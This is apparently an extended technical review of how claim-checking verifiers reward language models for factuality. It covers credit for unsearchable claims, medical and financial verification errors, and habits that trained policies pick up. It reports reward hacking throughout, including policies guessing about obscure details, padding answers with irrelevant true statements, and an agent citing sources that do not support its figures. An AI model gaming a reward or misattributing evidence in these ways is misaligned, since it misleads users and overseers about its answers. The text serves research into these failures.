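| Obscure, true | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Obscure, false | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Well documented, true | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Well documented, false | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If a claim fails when search finds nothing, a true obscure claim receives much less reward than a true well-documented one, so the policy does better to stay with familiar subjects. If such a claim passes instead, a false obscure claim is eight times as likely to pass as a false well-documented one, so a policy that has to guess is safest guessing about things nobody can look up, such as the name of the keeper's dog. Half credit halves both differences. It also makes individual scores vary less, since a true claim scores 0.5 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, but the average gap between true and false claims stays the same.

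### Making the claim or leaving it out

On average, then, $c$ determines only whether making an obscure claim earns more reward than omitting it, which also depends on the rest of the reward. If the reward is the average credit per claim, adding a claim helps only when its expected credit is above the answer's current average. Suppose that average is 0.5. With $c=0$, true and false obscure claims both lower it, and with $c=1$, both raise it. With $c=0.5$, a true claim has an expected credit of 0.6 and raises the average, while a false one has 0.4 and lowers it. But the same $c=0.5$ discourages both claims in an answer that averages 0.7 and encourages both in one that averages 0.3.

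The policy may also be unsure whether a claim is true. If the claim is true with probability $p$, its expected credit is $rp + (1-r)c$. Let $m$ be what omission pays. Setting $c=m$ makes the advantage of including the claim

$$rp + (1-r)m - m = r(p-m).$$

The claim now increases the expected reward only if $p$ is greater than $m$, however obscure it is. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) reports a precision score with this property, though for evaluation and not for training. The score divides supported claims by supported plus refuted claims, so a claim with no evidence either way doesn't affect it. The weakness is that the factor $r$ makes the penalty for a doubtful claim small when search rarely finds anything, and another part of the reward that favours detailed answers could easily outweigh it.

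All-or-nothing rewards change the balance between including and omitting a doubtful claim, because an answer loses nothing by omitting it if the rest passes. Under a contradiction-based reward, adding a claim never raises the reward by itself, but a false obscure claim is contradicted only 20% of the time. Five in the same answer would all escape contradiction about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), if the searches are independent. A reward that requires support for every claim, like the one Wang's team designed, practically forbids obscure claims, because five true ones would all pass only 0.03% of the time ($0.2^5$).

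One way to choose $c$ is to measure how often unsettled claims turn out to be true. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a score that counts an undecidable claim as half an error. Two annotators checked 570 such claims from 100 answers and found 57% factual. The share ranged from 68% for GPT-4o to 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, so a credit that is fair for one model may be too generous for another. It may also become too generous for the same model during training, if the policy learns that it loses little reward by guessing when search can't settle the claim.

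Some undecidable claims are opinions rather than obscure facts. The Llama model called a guidebook to the Debian operating system "a solid foundation", which the verifier could not settle. A smaller Llama model described the same book as a guide to Debian's basics, and the verifier marked that as supported. Penalising undecidable claims therefore also penalises opinions that the verifier has mistaken for factual claims.

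Another option is to let the judge use its own knowledge when search finds nothing, as Factcheck-GPT does. In tests by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, Factcheck-GPT generally matched human labels on individual claims more often than their own verifier, which labels a claim undecidable if search finds nothing. But their verifier's scores for whole answers correlated better with human judgements, and they warn that a model's memory is unreliable for new information. In training, the judge would also accept any factual error that it shares with the policy.

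### When finding nothing is evidence

The worked example assumes that search is equally likely to find a page for a true claim and for a false one. Silence then reveals nothing about the claim. In some fields, however, true claims nearly always leave a record. Suppose that a search finds a relevant page for 95% of real planets but for only 20% of planets that do not exist. Silence now follows 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so it is 16 times as likely when the claim is false. The gap between the expected scores becomes

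$$0.95 + 0.05c - 0.8c = 0.95 - 0.75c,$$

which is largest when silence earns nothing. The reverse can also happen. If popular myths attract published corrections while ordinary facts go unrecorded, silence is a mild sign of truth, and the gap grows with $c$.

Two studies from 2026 adopt opposite rules for such claims. In one, Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from LLMpedia, a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that three language models wrote from memory. A judge checked up to ten claims per article in a random sample, using Wikipedia and, separately, a set of vetted websites. It was instructed to call a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with it, and "insufficient" whenever information was missing. The judge still sometimes confused the two, and a program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts because the judge's explanation described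 a lack of evidence. In a sample of 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, a human reviewer agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones.

As subjects became more obscure, the share of claims with insufficient evidence rose from 4% one link from the starting article to 43% six links away, even though these figures cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page. The share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%. These data cannot establish whether the model states more falsehoods about obscure subjects, though Saeed and Razniewski conclude that it does not and that the evaluation simply cannot verify the model's knowledge of them. Six links away, the evidence refuted 1% of claims and left 43% unsettled, so even if the verdicts are correct, the false share could be anywhere from 1% to 44%. If these unsettled claims were false as often as those in the FactBench sample, about a fifth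 of all claims at that distance would be false. That sample came from other models and other questions, so the figure only illustrates how many false claims could be among the unsettled ones.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule. It tests whether research agents can establish the scientific consensus on 718 claims from five expert-curated databases in molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. The agents had to answer "refute" if they found a contradiction or if a thorough search found nothing to substantiate the claim, and "uncertain" if the relevant evidence was ambiguous or conflicting. The reasoning is that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof, so "refute" means that the evidence does not justify accepting the claim, which is weaker than saying it is false.

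The rule depends heavily on the search being thorough. On 406 claims about protein interactions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the database labels 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract chosen by an expert, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a search. In both cases it answered "refute" too often because it treated a failure to find support as evidence against the claim. ProClaim, an agent built by the team that ran this test, keeps a structured record of what it has found and uses it to choose its next search. It agreed with the labels on 80% of the claims from one protein database and 78% from the other.

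The contrast was greatest for 85 claims about long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei, of which 77 were true. The table shows how three systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, handled these claims. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

| System | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, five abstracts | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| FIRE, which searches repeatedly | 8% | 12% | 80% |
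| ProClaim | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Only eight of these claims were false, so most of the errors in the first two rows must be true claims that the system refuted. FIRE's result also shows that repeated searching does not make a search thorough.

ProClaim read about 610,000 to 1.2 million tokens per claim, depending on the database, compared with at most 2,400 for a single search. Even at the lower figure, the training step of 28,000 claims described earlier would require reading about 17 billion tokens. A reward that has to run at that scale will usually rely on something closer to the single search, for which the rule worked badly.

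The study also does not measure how often claims with no record are false. Most of its "refute" labels are based on evidence against the claim, such as a curator's stated reason for rejecting an interaction or a later finding that a planet was a false detection. It therefore tests how well agents recover an established consensus and how often they mistake a poor search for a negative result.

It is reasonable to count an empty search against a claim when the field keeps good records, the search covers them, and the verdict is used to decide whether to accept the claim for now, as when a curator decides what to add to a database. It is reasonable never to treat an empty search as refutation for biographies and local history, where most true details appear on no searchable page, and for specialist subjects whose sources a search engine cannot reach. *AVeriTeC* (2023) takes this second approach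 for general fact-checking. Many fact-checking agencies mark a claim as refuted when they find no support for it, but *AVeriTeC* instructs annotators to choose "not enough evidence" instead. They may still choose "refuted" if they find evidence that the claim is unlikely.

The choice between these verdict rules matters for a contradiction-based reward but not for a support-based one, which gives no credit for either verdict. If a developer using a contradiction-based reward adopted Ai and colleagues' rule, every unsuccessful search would count as a contradiction, and the policy would lose its reward for true but obscure claims.

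### Evidence collected before training

The chance that search finds nothing on a claim can also change during training, especially if the evidence is fixed in advance. For Binary RAR, Chen and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than three stored pages because sparse evidence is often too weak to verify an answer. This probably removed many obscure subjects. The search used a reference answer, so the remaining pages suit answers that resemble it. The policy's answers may resemble it less as training goes on, and the contradiction-based reward itself pushes them toward claims the pages don't cover.

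Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, the stored pages cover ten of them, and half of the claims in each group are false. The reward discourages the five false claims that the pages contradict, so the policy learns to drop them. Fifteen claims remain. The pages do not cover ten of them, and five of those ten are false. If the policy then restores the answer's length by adding five details that the pages do not cover, and so cannot contradict, the share of claims that the pages do not cover rises from 50% to 75% with no change in the stored evidence. The answer now passes every time, so the verifier gives the policy no further signal for improving it. In a more favourable case, the policy might learn to drop doubtful claims in general, including those that the pages do not cover.

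A support-based reward that uses the same stored pages has the opposite effect. New claims outside the pages earn nothing even if they are true, so the reward encourages the policy to return to the topics of the reference answer. Searches that find nothing may then become rarer, but answers may also become narrower.

When the retrieved evidence addresses none of an answer's claims, the reward stops working. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes this problem in KnowRL, a training method whose factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Open-ended questions have no such title, so the term provides no signal for them, much like the outcome-only reward that Arunkumar and colleagues tested. Chen's team tried scoring answers by the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict. They saw an advantage in the missing signal, because irrelevant pages then give every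 answer the same reward and add no noise. However, training cannot correct false claims on those prompts. Searching again for what the policy currently writes would help, but it would bring back the repeated searching that storing the pages was meant to avoid.

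## What can a verifier not look up in medicine and finance?

Medicine and finance are far better documented than local history. Journals publish clinical trials, and regulators publish drug labels and company accounts. But a verifier cannot reach all of this material, and much of what it can reach applies only to a certain kind of patient, country or accounting period. Good records also don't guarantee supported answers. The Reddit Answers audit found a high unsupported rate for finance.

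### What a medical search misses

PubMed, the main public index of medical research, shows the abstracts of most papers, but many of the full texts require a subscription, so a verifier that searches the open web must often check a claim about a trial against a summary of a few hundred words. Suppose an abstract says that a new drug reduced strokes by 20% in people over 60, and only the full paper mentions that the trial excluded people with kidney disease. If the policy writes only that the drug reduces strokes in people over 60, factual precision is 1 because the abstract supports the claim. Adding the exclusion lowers factual precision to 1/2 because the abstract doesn't mention it, so the reward favours leaving out a true and important warning.

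Guidelines create a different problem because they change. An old guideline usually stays online, along with many pages that repeat it, so a verifier can still find plenty of support for a claim that was correct in 2019 but no longer is. *Verifiable by Construction* warns that even a fully supported claim may be wrong for this reason.

Guidelines also differ between countries. American guidelines define high blood pressure as a clinic reading of 130/80 or more, while European ones use 140/90. A reading of 132/82 therefore counts as high blood pressure in Boston but not in Berlin. A verifier can find an official page supporting either answer, and which one it finds may depend on the language of the query.

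### A safe dose for the wrong patient

Whether a claim is true can depend on the patient. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old who weighs 13 kilograms, and the policy outputs, "The usual dose of paracetamol is 1 gram, up to four times a day." That is correct for most adults. But a common dose for children is 15 milligrams per kilogram, which is 195 milligrams for this child, so 1 gram is about five times that dose. Four 1-gram doses in a day could cause the child severe liver damage.

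The verifier extracts the claim and checks it separately from the question. The sentence makes sense alone, so the extractor doesn't add the child's age or weight. Search returns a leaflet for adults, and the judge correctly marks the claim as supported by it. A contradiction-based reward probably also lets the claim pass, because a page about children's doses does not contradict a statement about the usual dose.

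A correct answer could even score lower than the dangerous one. If the policy's answer is that this child should receive 195 milligrams, no page may contain that number, and a strict judge may not do the multiplication. Training would then favour the dangerous answer. An extractor that included the patient's details in every claim would prevent the judge from accepting the dangerous answer, but the correct one could still be rejected unless the judge could also calculate the dose.

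A verifier also cannot look up online whether a patient is pregnant, how well their kidneys work, or which other medicines they take. These facts are in the patient's medical record, so the verifier can use them only if the user has stated them or the developer supplies the record.

### Overstating a guideline and adding to it

Even when given the right guideline, models often claim more than their evidence supports. *Verifiable by Construction* tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections and had to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quote appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether the quote supported the whole claim. On a sample of 70 cases, the language model's verdicts closely matched those of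 two of the study's authors (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

Most models could copy quotes accurately, but the quotes often covered only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quote to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotes fully supported only 37.1% of all its claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which makes full support harder, but it also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

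Added together, the 14 models produced 7,049 claims with an accurate quote. The quotes fell short of supporting 3,145 of them, for the following reasons:

| Shortfall | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added point | The claim says to start aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the quote gives no start date | 2,725 | 87% |
| Overstated strength | "Should" becomes "must" | 293 | 9% |
| Overstated scope | Advice for patients with diabetes becomes advice for everyone | 115 | 4% |
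| Association stated as cause | A factor linked to a disease becomes its cause | 12 | 0.4% |

A language model searched the sections that each model had read and found the missing evidence for 2,453 claims, about 90% of those with an added point, so most of the added points were not invented. If a support-based reward checked only the quotes, a model could therefore satisfy it by giving longer quotes, with no change in accuracy.

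Overstatements are rarer, but they may be more dangerous because the quote already covers the right subject. The judge found contradictions between quote and claim in only two of the 7,049 cases, so a reward that penalized only contradictions would have accepted nearly all the overstatements. The questions were also easier than real ones in one important respect, since each was generated from a guideline section that contained the answer.

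### How well do judges handle medical claims?

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared four judges on 2,035 claims from two datasets. SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, and CliniFact pairs claims about clinical research with publications. Each claim came with a single source text, from which the system retrieved the five most relevant sentences.

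Retrieval worked well on this limited task, though searching the whole medical literature would be much harder. For 94.0% of the claims in a separate SciFact sample, the five retrieved sentences included at least one that human annotators had marked as evidence. Matching by meaning alone reached 93.4%, and matching by keywords alone reached 92.8%.

Three of the judges were general-purpose language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The fourth was a small model trained only to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, a task called natural language inference (NLI). The table gives error rates calculated from the published results. Unsupported claims include those the source contradicts.

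| Judge | Unsupported claims accepted (of 1,177) | Supported claims rejected (of 858) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 37 (3%) | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 (8%) | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 236 (20%) | 18% |
| NLI model | at least 447 (38%) | 32% |

The NLI model did badly partly because of how the team combined its scores. For each sentence, the model estimated the probability of support, contradiction and neither, but the team compared only the first two. For one claim that lacked enough evidence, the model gave 97% of its weighted probability to "neither". Support made up 55% of the rest, above the 52% threshold, so the system accepted the claim. Used as a reward, this rule would often give credit for claims that the evidence barely addressed.

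Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a claim counted as supported or contradicted only if the NLI model and a language model agreed. The average F1 score across the three verdicts fell for every language model, for example from 0.794 to 0.739 for Qwen3, and they conclude that the rule failed. The result is more mixed for a verifier used as a reward. By calculation from their figures, the rule roughly halved the number of unsupported claims that Llama and Mistral accepted, to about 50 and 120, but under it they rejected 42% and 38% of the supported claims.

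These rates may not apply to other medical claims. All the contradicted claims came from SciFact and all the claims with insufficient evidence came from CliniFact, so a difference in rates between the two verdicts could come partly from the datasets. The team also left out 383 CliniFact claims labelled "inconclusive", where a judge may most easily overstate what a trial found.

Some tools adapt the verifier to medicine. *MedScore* (2025) splits free-form medical answers into claims using a method designed for such text. It can then check the claims against a model's own knowledge, a custom set of documents or a medical search collection. A claim's verdict may depend on which of these the developer chooses. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, which tests whether the web pages a model cites support its medical statements. It uses 1,200 questions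 based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, Reddit and UpToDate (a subscription reference for doctors). Clinicians annotated 284 question-and-answer pairs. According to *Verifiable by Construction*, SourceCheckup's judge found that at least half of a model's responses lacked full support.

### Training on medical claim checks

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, used a claim check as part of the reward for a medical agent with seven billion parameters. The agent searches guidelines, drug databases and PubMed abstracts, lists its evidence as separate claims with citations, and then answers a question that has a known answer. An NLI model estimates the probability that a cited search result entails each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score $F$ is the average. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, $F$ is −0.5. The full reward is

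$$R = A \cdot \mathbb{1}[F>0] + 0.2V + 0.5F - 0.1\min\left(\frac{T}{8},1\right),$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and $T$ is the number of searches. Suppose the agent answers correctly after three relevant searches and all its claims score 0.9. It receives 1.61. If one claim drops to 0.6, the agent loses the credit for its correct answer and receives −0.09.

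The team compared this reward with one based only on the final answer. The table shows the results, with GPT-5.5 as a held-out judge of the citations. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or its citations do not support it.

| Agent | Correct answers | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Rewarded for the final answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
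| Rewarded with the claim check | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The agent rewarded only for answers often relied on memory and cited sources that did not contain its claims. In one case, it correctly recommended the diabetes drug empagliflozin but said a trial had shown a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. This is reward hacking of a kind, but the reward contained no claim check, so it is not evidence that a policy exploited one.

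Two physicians reviewed 300 cited claims and found a similar gap between the two trained agents, with 29.9% of claims unsupported for the first and 5.2% for the second. The sample deliberately included more suspect claims, so these rates are not estimates for all answers. The physicians and GPT-5.5 agreed on 91.3% of claims. Most disagreements involved a simple medical inference. For example, a drug label may advise against a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30, and the agent may conclude that a patient with a value of 72 needs no dose change. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%, so GPT-5.5 was too strict by clinical standards.

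The NLI model used in training was less reliable. On 200 annotated pairs, it missed about 16% of the unsupported claims, which gave the policy something to exploit. Chen and colleagues looked for three ways of doing so:

- The agent might put its intended answer into the search query. The similarity between queries and answers was 0.41, close to the 0.38 before reinforcement learning.
- It might write vaguely. Its sentences contained 2.3 specific medical terms on average, compared with 2.1 for the agent rewarded only for answers.
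- It might copy the evidence. Its overlap with the source text rose only from 0.31 to 0.34.

These averages show no clear exploitation, although a habit that appears in only a few answers might not noticeably change them. When the team doubled the weight on $F$ to 1.0, it reported hedging, and accuracy fell to 74.1%. This result is the closest to exploitation in the study, which does not quantify the hedging.

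In this experiment, training the NLI model on medical text made a modest difference, much smaller than the difference made by the claim check itself. With a version trained on general text, the agent's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.9%, and its agreement with the evidence that physicians considered important fell from 82.6 to 79.5 on an F1 scale of 0 to 100.

*G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to explain medical reports to patients. Its verifier searches about 20,000 drug-label entries, 18,200 textbook passages and 16,000 guideline passages. It credits a claim only if the claim is supported and is relevant to the patient's report or question. The reward also compares the number of valid claims with a target for each case, to discourage short answers.

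The support check receives the claim and the retrieved passages, while the relevance check receives the claim, the report and the conversation. A claim giving the adult dose of paracetamol could therefore pass both, since a drug label supports it and it addresses the parent's question. The search query draws on the user's question, so it might retrieve the children's dose, but the support check would still have to identify the claim as being about a child.

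When the search finds no evidence, the verifier accepts a claim if it fits "established medical consensus", which the judge model assesses from what it learned in training. Xie and colleagues chose this rule to avoid penalising ordinary medical knowledge. As with Factcheck-GPT, the judge and the policy may share an error, such as advice from an outdated guideline, and the verifier would then accept it.

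The share of supported claims rose from 93.5% to 96.6% with an eight-billion-parameter policy. When the team removed retrieval from the reward, the share reached only 94.3%, so the curated sources accounted for most of the gain. Three clinicians who compared anonymous answers to 250 cases also preferred the trained model to models trained by two other methods. The paper reports no test for exploitation. Researchers did not observe a policy exploiting missing or outdated sources in either of these medical projects, so that risk is an inference from the verifiers' design and errors.

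### The right number in the wrong year

Financial claims usually contain numbers, and a number that is correct for one period can be wrong for another. Apple's accounts for fiscal 2025 give revenue for three years in one table row: $416,161 million for 2025, $391,035 million for 2024 and $383,285 million for 2023. Suppose the policy writes that Apple's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $391 billion, which is $25 billion too low. If the retrieved passage contains the row but not the column headings, the judge accepts the claim because the number matches one in the revenue row.

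The error can also spread to other claims. If the policy treats the 2024 and 2023 figures as those for 2025 and 2024, it will report growth of 2.0% instead of 6.4%. A program that repeats the division will confirm the 2.0%, because the arithmetic is correct. Even the right row can mislead, because Apple's fiscal year ends in September, so its 2025 figure includes sales from the last three months of 2024.

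In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake "right number, wrong account". They tested three AI agents on 540 questions about American company filings and checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right thing. The table shows mistakes the agents made.

| What was wrong | The agent's answer | The correct answer |
|---|---|---|
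| Entity | The Point72 investment group held 256 shares of Take-Two | 2,854,645 shares (256 belonged to one firm in the group) |
| Concept | ExxonMobil's current debt was $4,892 million | $4,955 million (the other figure covers only long-term debt due within a year) |
| Period | Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year was $7,832 million at the end of fiscal 2026 | $9,227 million (the other figure comes from a first-quarter report) |
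| Unit | A deferred-pay entry at JPMorgan was $0.54 million | $542 |

A check that looks only for the number in the source catches almost none of the claims that refer to the wrong thing. Calculations from the published results show that it would have accepted all such claims by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 96% of those by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These errors made up between 5% and 15% of all scored claims, and more than half on questions about the combined holdings of several related firms.

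A figure's units can depend on rules that the page does not state. Large American investment managers report their holdings on Form 13F. They gave values in thousands of dollars before January 3, 2023, and have given them in dollars since then. An entry of 5,000 therefore means $5 million in an older filing and $5,000 in a newer one. Currencies cause similar errors, for instance when a page uses "$" for Canadian dollars.

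Companies also revise their accounts. Suppose a company reports revenue of $500 million for 2024 and then sells a division. Its next annual report may give revenue for 2024 as $430 million, to allow a fair comparison with the smaller business. Both figures appear in official filings, and a verifier may find either. Amendments to Form 13F complicate checking further, because some replace the earlier list of holdings and others only add to it.

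Many figures appear only in tables, which a retriever built for prose may miss or break up. *FinGround* (2026) describes a financial claim checker that also corrects answers. Without its table search, the share of hallucinated content on one benchmark rose from 3.8% to 10.6%. Other figures, such as analysts' forecasts and many bond prices, are in paid databases. A verifier without a subscription can find only the numbers repeated in news articles and company announcements.

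Market prices are also hard to verify because they change within hours. If a developer collects evidence in March and trains in June, the reward favours answers that give March's share price. Live search avoids this, but it may return a price from after the policy wrote its answer, and the verifier may then mark a correct claim as false. The verifier can judge such a claim reliably only if it has both the time the claim refers to and the price at that time.

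### Error rates on company filings

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 357 answers from financial agents, of which 190 were wrong. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 read each question and the agent's full record of searches and calculations. It accepted 120 of the wrong answers (63%) and 155 of the 167 correct ones.

A language model sorted the 190 errors by their earliest cause, and no human checked its classification. In 145 cases, the agent's evidence was missing, wrong or unsupported, and in 32 the agent used the wrong definition, method or interpretation. Only two were arithmetic or accounting errors, so repeating the calculations would have caught very few. The model classed three as wrong-period errors, though it may have counted some mismatched years under other categories.

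FinVerify has a language model extract the numbers, periods and units, and then uses fixed rules to accept the answer, reject it or abstain. It accepted only 21 of the wrong answers, but also only 69 of the correct ones. Suppose a developer rewards accepted answers and gives nothing for the rest. The difference between the rewarded shares of correct and wrong answers, which is the $J$ of Rad and colleagues, is then

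$$\frac{155}{167} - \frac{120}{190} \approx 0.30 \quad\text{for the judge and}\quad \frac{69}{167} - \frac{21}{190} \approx 0.30 \quad\text{for FinVerify}.$$

By this measure, the two would be equally good rewards. But Arunkumar and colleagues found that lenient errors do more damage than strict ones, which favours FinVerify. However, FinVerify had some advantage in this comparison, because the team derived its categories of checks from these same 190 errors and gave it filing tables that the judge did not see.

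Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, tested several verifiers on 600 questions about totals in company accounts. They removed each total from the evidence, so a model had to calculate it from the other figures. VeriFin takes its figures from XBRL, a format in which companies label each number with its meaning, period and unit. It finds the appropriate formula without looking at the proposed answer, and a program then checks whether the answer follows. FinDVer and VerifierFC use language models to assess financial or numerical claims. The table shows how the four methods handled answers from Qwen3-30B, with some counts calculated from published percentages.

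| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted (of about 232) | Correct answers accepted (of about 368) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 87 | 166 |
| FinDVer | 34 | about 259 |
| VerifierFC | 27 | about 77 |
| VeriFin | 0 | 304 |

VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and still accepted more correct answers than any other verifier in the test, so stricter checking does not always mean rejecting more good claims. But the test suited VeriFin unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from relationships between figures that companies declare in XBRL, and VeriFin checks answers against those same relationships.

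The judge's errors also varied with the task. Guan and colleagues found that their Claude Haiku judge rejected about half of the correct answers on this benchmark (247), although it had accepted 93% of the correct agent answers. This is probably because the missing totals required a calculation, like the claim about the keepers' 97 years at Carrow Head.

*FinVerBench* (2026) used 1,985 examples to test whether models could find errors deliberately inserted into company accounts. The models' results depended mainly on how readily they reported an error. The paper also found that better judgement could not settle some cases, because the XBRL data lacked the necessary figures.

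None of these financial studies trained a policy on the verifier's verdicts, so exploitation in finance is an inference from verifier errors. The mechanism is plausible because agents already copy numbers correctly but give them the wrong meaning, and simple checks accept nearly all of these numbers.

### What curated sources add and leave out

A curated collection removes many of the problems with open search. Its owner can exclude unreliable pages, delete superseded guidelines and record the country and date of each document. XBRL labels each number with its period and unit, which would prevent the error about Apple's revenue if the verifier also identified the period in the question.

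FinVerify's benefit depends on the structured XBRL data. With that data, it accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions on the benchmark of missing totals. On two benchmarks that supplied only text and tables, it was little better than the ordinary judge at rejecting wrong answers. On one, 89.0% of the answers FinVerify accepted were correct, compared with 85.2% for the judge. On the other, the figures were 92.1% and 93.1%.

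A verifier must still match the claim to the right entry. VeriFin rejected a correct answer about fiscal 2025 because it had compared the answer with data for fiscal 2026. Zhu and colleagues also found errors in their own scoring program. After they fixed it, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that the program counted as referring to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers had not changed. If the uncorrected program had supplied a reward, it would have penalised almost a quarter of the claims because of its own errors.

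Curated sources also leave out a lot. The American XBRL data do not cover private companies, current share prices or, in most cases, the reasons for a change in profit. A verifier cannot use American heart guidelines to answer a question about treatment in Germany, and no guideline contains a particular patient's weight. Collections can also become outdated, though the effect may be small at first. MedAgent-R1 used a 2024 index of PubMed abstracts, yet it correctly answered 73 of 100 new questions about guideline changes from 2025, close to its usual score.

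When a claim falls outside the collection, the search finds nothing, and the designer must again decide what reward to give. G-CARL lets the judge decide from memory, which makes gaps in the collection easier to exploit. VeriFin abstains instead. It abstained on at most 3% of the questions about missing totals, but on 18% to 51% of a broader set of financial questions, depending on which model wrote the answers. If abstentions earn no reward, the policy has an incentive to avoid questions of interpretation and report figures that companies have already labelled.

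## Which claims do models learn to make when supported claims are rewarded?

Most of the medical and financial studies tested verifiers but didn't use them to train policies, so they don't show what a policy would learn from the verdicts. Three other projects trained policies on claim checks for general questions and recorded how the answers changed. Across these projects, the policies learned four habits, and the table illustrates each with an invented answer to "Tell me about Carrow Head lighthouse."

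| Habit | Answer |
|---|---|
| Fewer claims | It opened in 1871. |
| Safe generalities | It is a coastal lighthouse that helped ships to navigate. |
| True but irrelevant facts | It is a lighthouse. The Lighthouse of Alexandria was one of the Seven Wonders of the Ancient World. |
| Refusal | I don't have reliable information about this lighthouse. |

These answers contain no false claims, so even a perfect judge with perfect search would find no errors in them. The policy exploits qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as whether the answer is useful, rather than a verifier's mistakes.

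*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the same two problems when a judge scores answers against a list of criteria. Stronger judges made fewer wrong decisions about individual criteria. But even with strong judges, a trained policy could score higher than the original policy on the criteria and still lose to it when similar judges compared whole answers without the list, because the trained policy had become worse in ways the list did not cover.

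### Higher precision, worse answers

Chen and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each, and then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 other prompts. The table shows average results on six sets of factual questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's, so 50% means the two models tied overall.

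| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance, detail (weight 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
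| Precision, relevance, detail (weight 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded only precision raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o picked the original model's answers more often than the trained model's. Fine-tuning alone had raised precision to 55.9%, with a win rate of 51.0%, so reinforcement learning added about 14 of the 24.7 points and lowered the win rate by 7.5 points.

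In the paper's introduction, the team reports that a reward for factuality alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. In the table, however, the number of supported claims rose, although the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator of $F/(T+1)$, which favours longer answers of equal precision, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 30 earns 0.97, while one with 5 out of 5 earns 0.83.

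Adding an explicit detail term raised both detail and precision, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The rise in precision is surprising because a longer answer has more room for error and might be expected to lower it. The Meta team found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Such statements raise both measures because the policy can produce many of them without making a mistake.

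An extreme example comes from an early experiment with the prompt: "Who is Leon Wildes?" The policy correctly called him an immigration attorney, wrote that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

The relevance term, which added 0.1 if the original Llama model judged the new answer better than the reference answer, largely solved this problem. With precision and relevance in the reward, the win rate rose to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than when the reward used precision alone. But when the detail term had a weight of 0.1, the win rate fell to 45.7%. At that weight, increasing the number of supported claims from 20 to 44 added $0.1 \ln(45/21) \approx 0.076$ to the reward, close to the 0.1 for winning the comparison.

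Even the version with a relevance term and no detail term may have padded its answers to the hardest questions. On Factory-Hard, a set of questions that people checked and chose for difficulty, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, while the win rate was 47.1%. The policy could not search for information. Its longer reasoning may have helped it remember more, but some of the additional claims were probably generalities.

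A policy can learn these habits without reinforcement learning. The team also used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The more precise answer in each pair counted as better, and the two differed in length by no more than about 10%, so the policy could not learn simply to write less. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%, so the answers still got worse in other ways when length was controlled.

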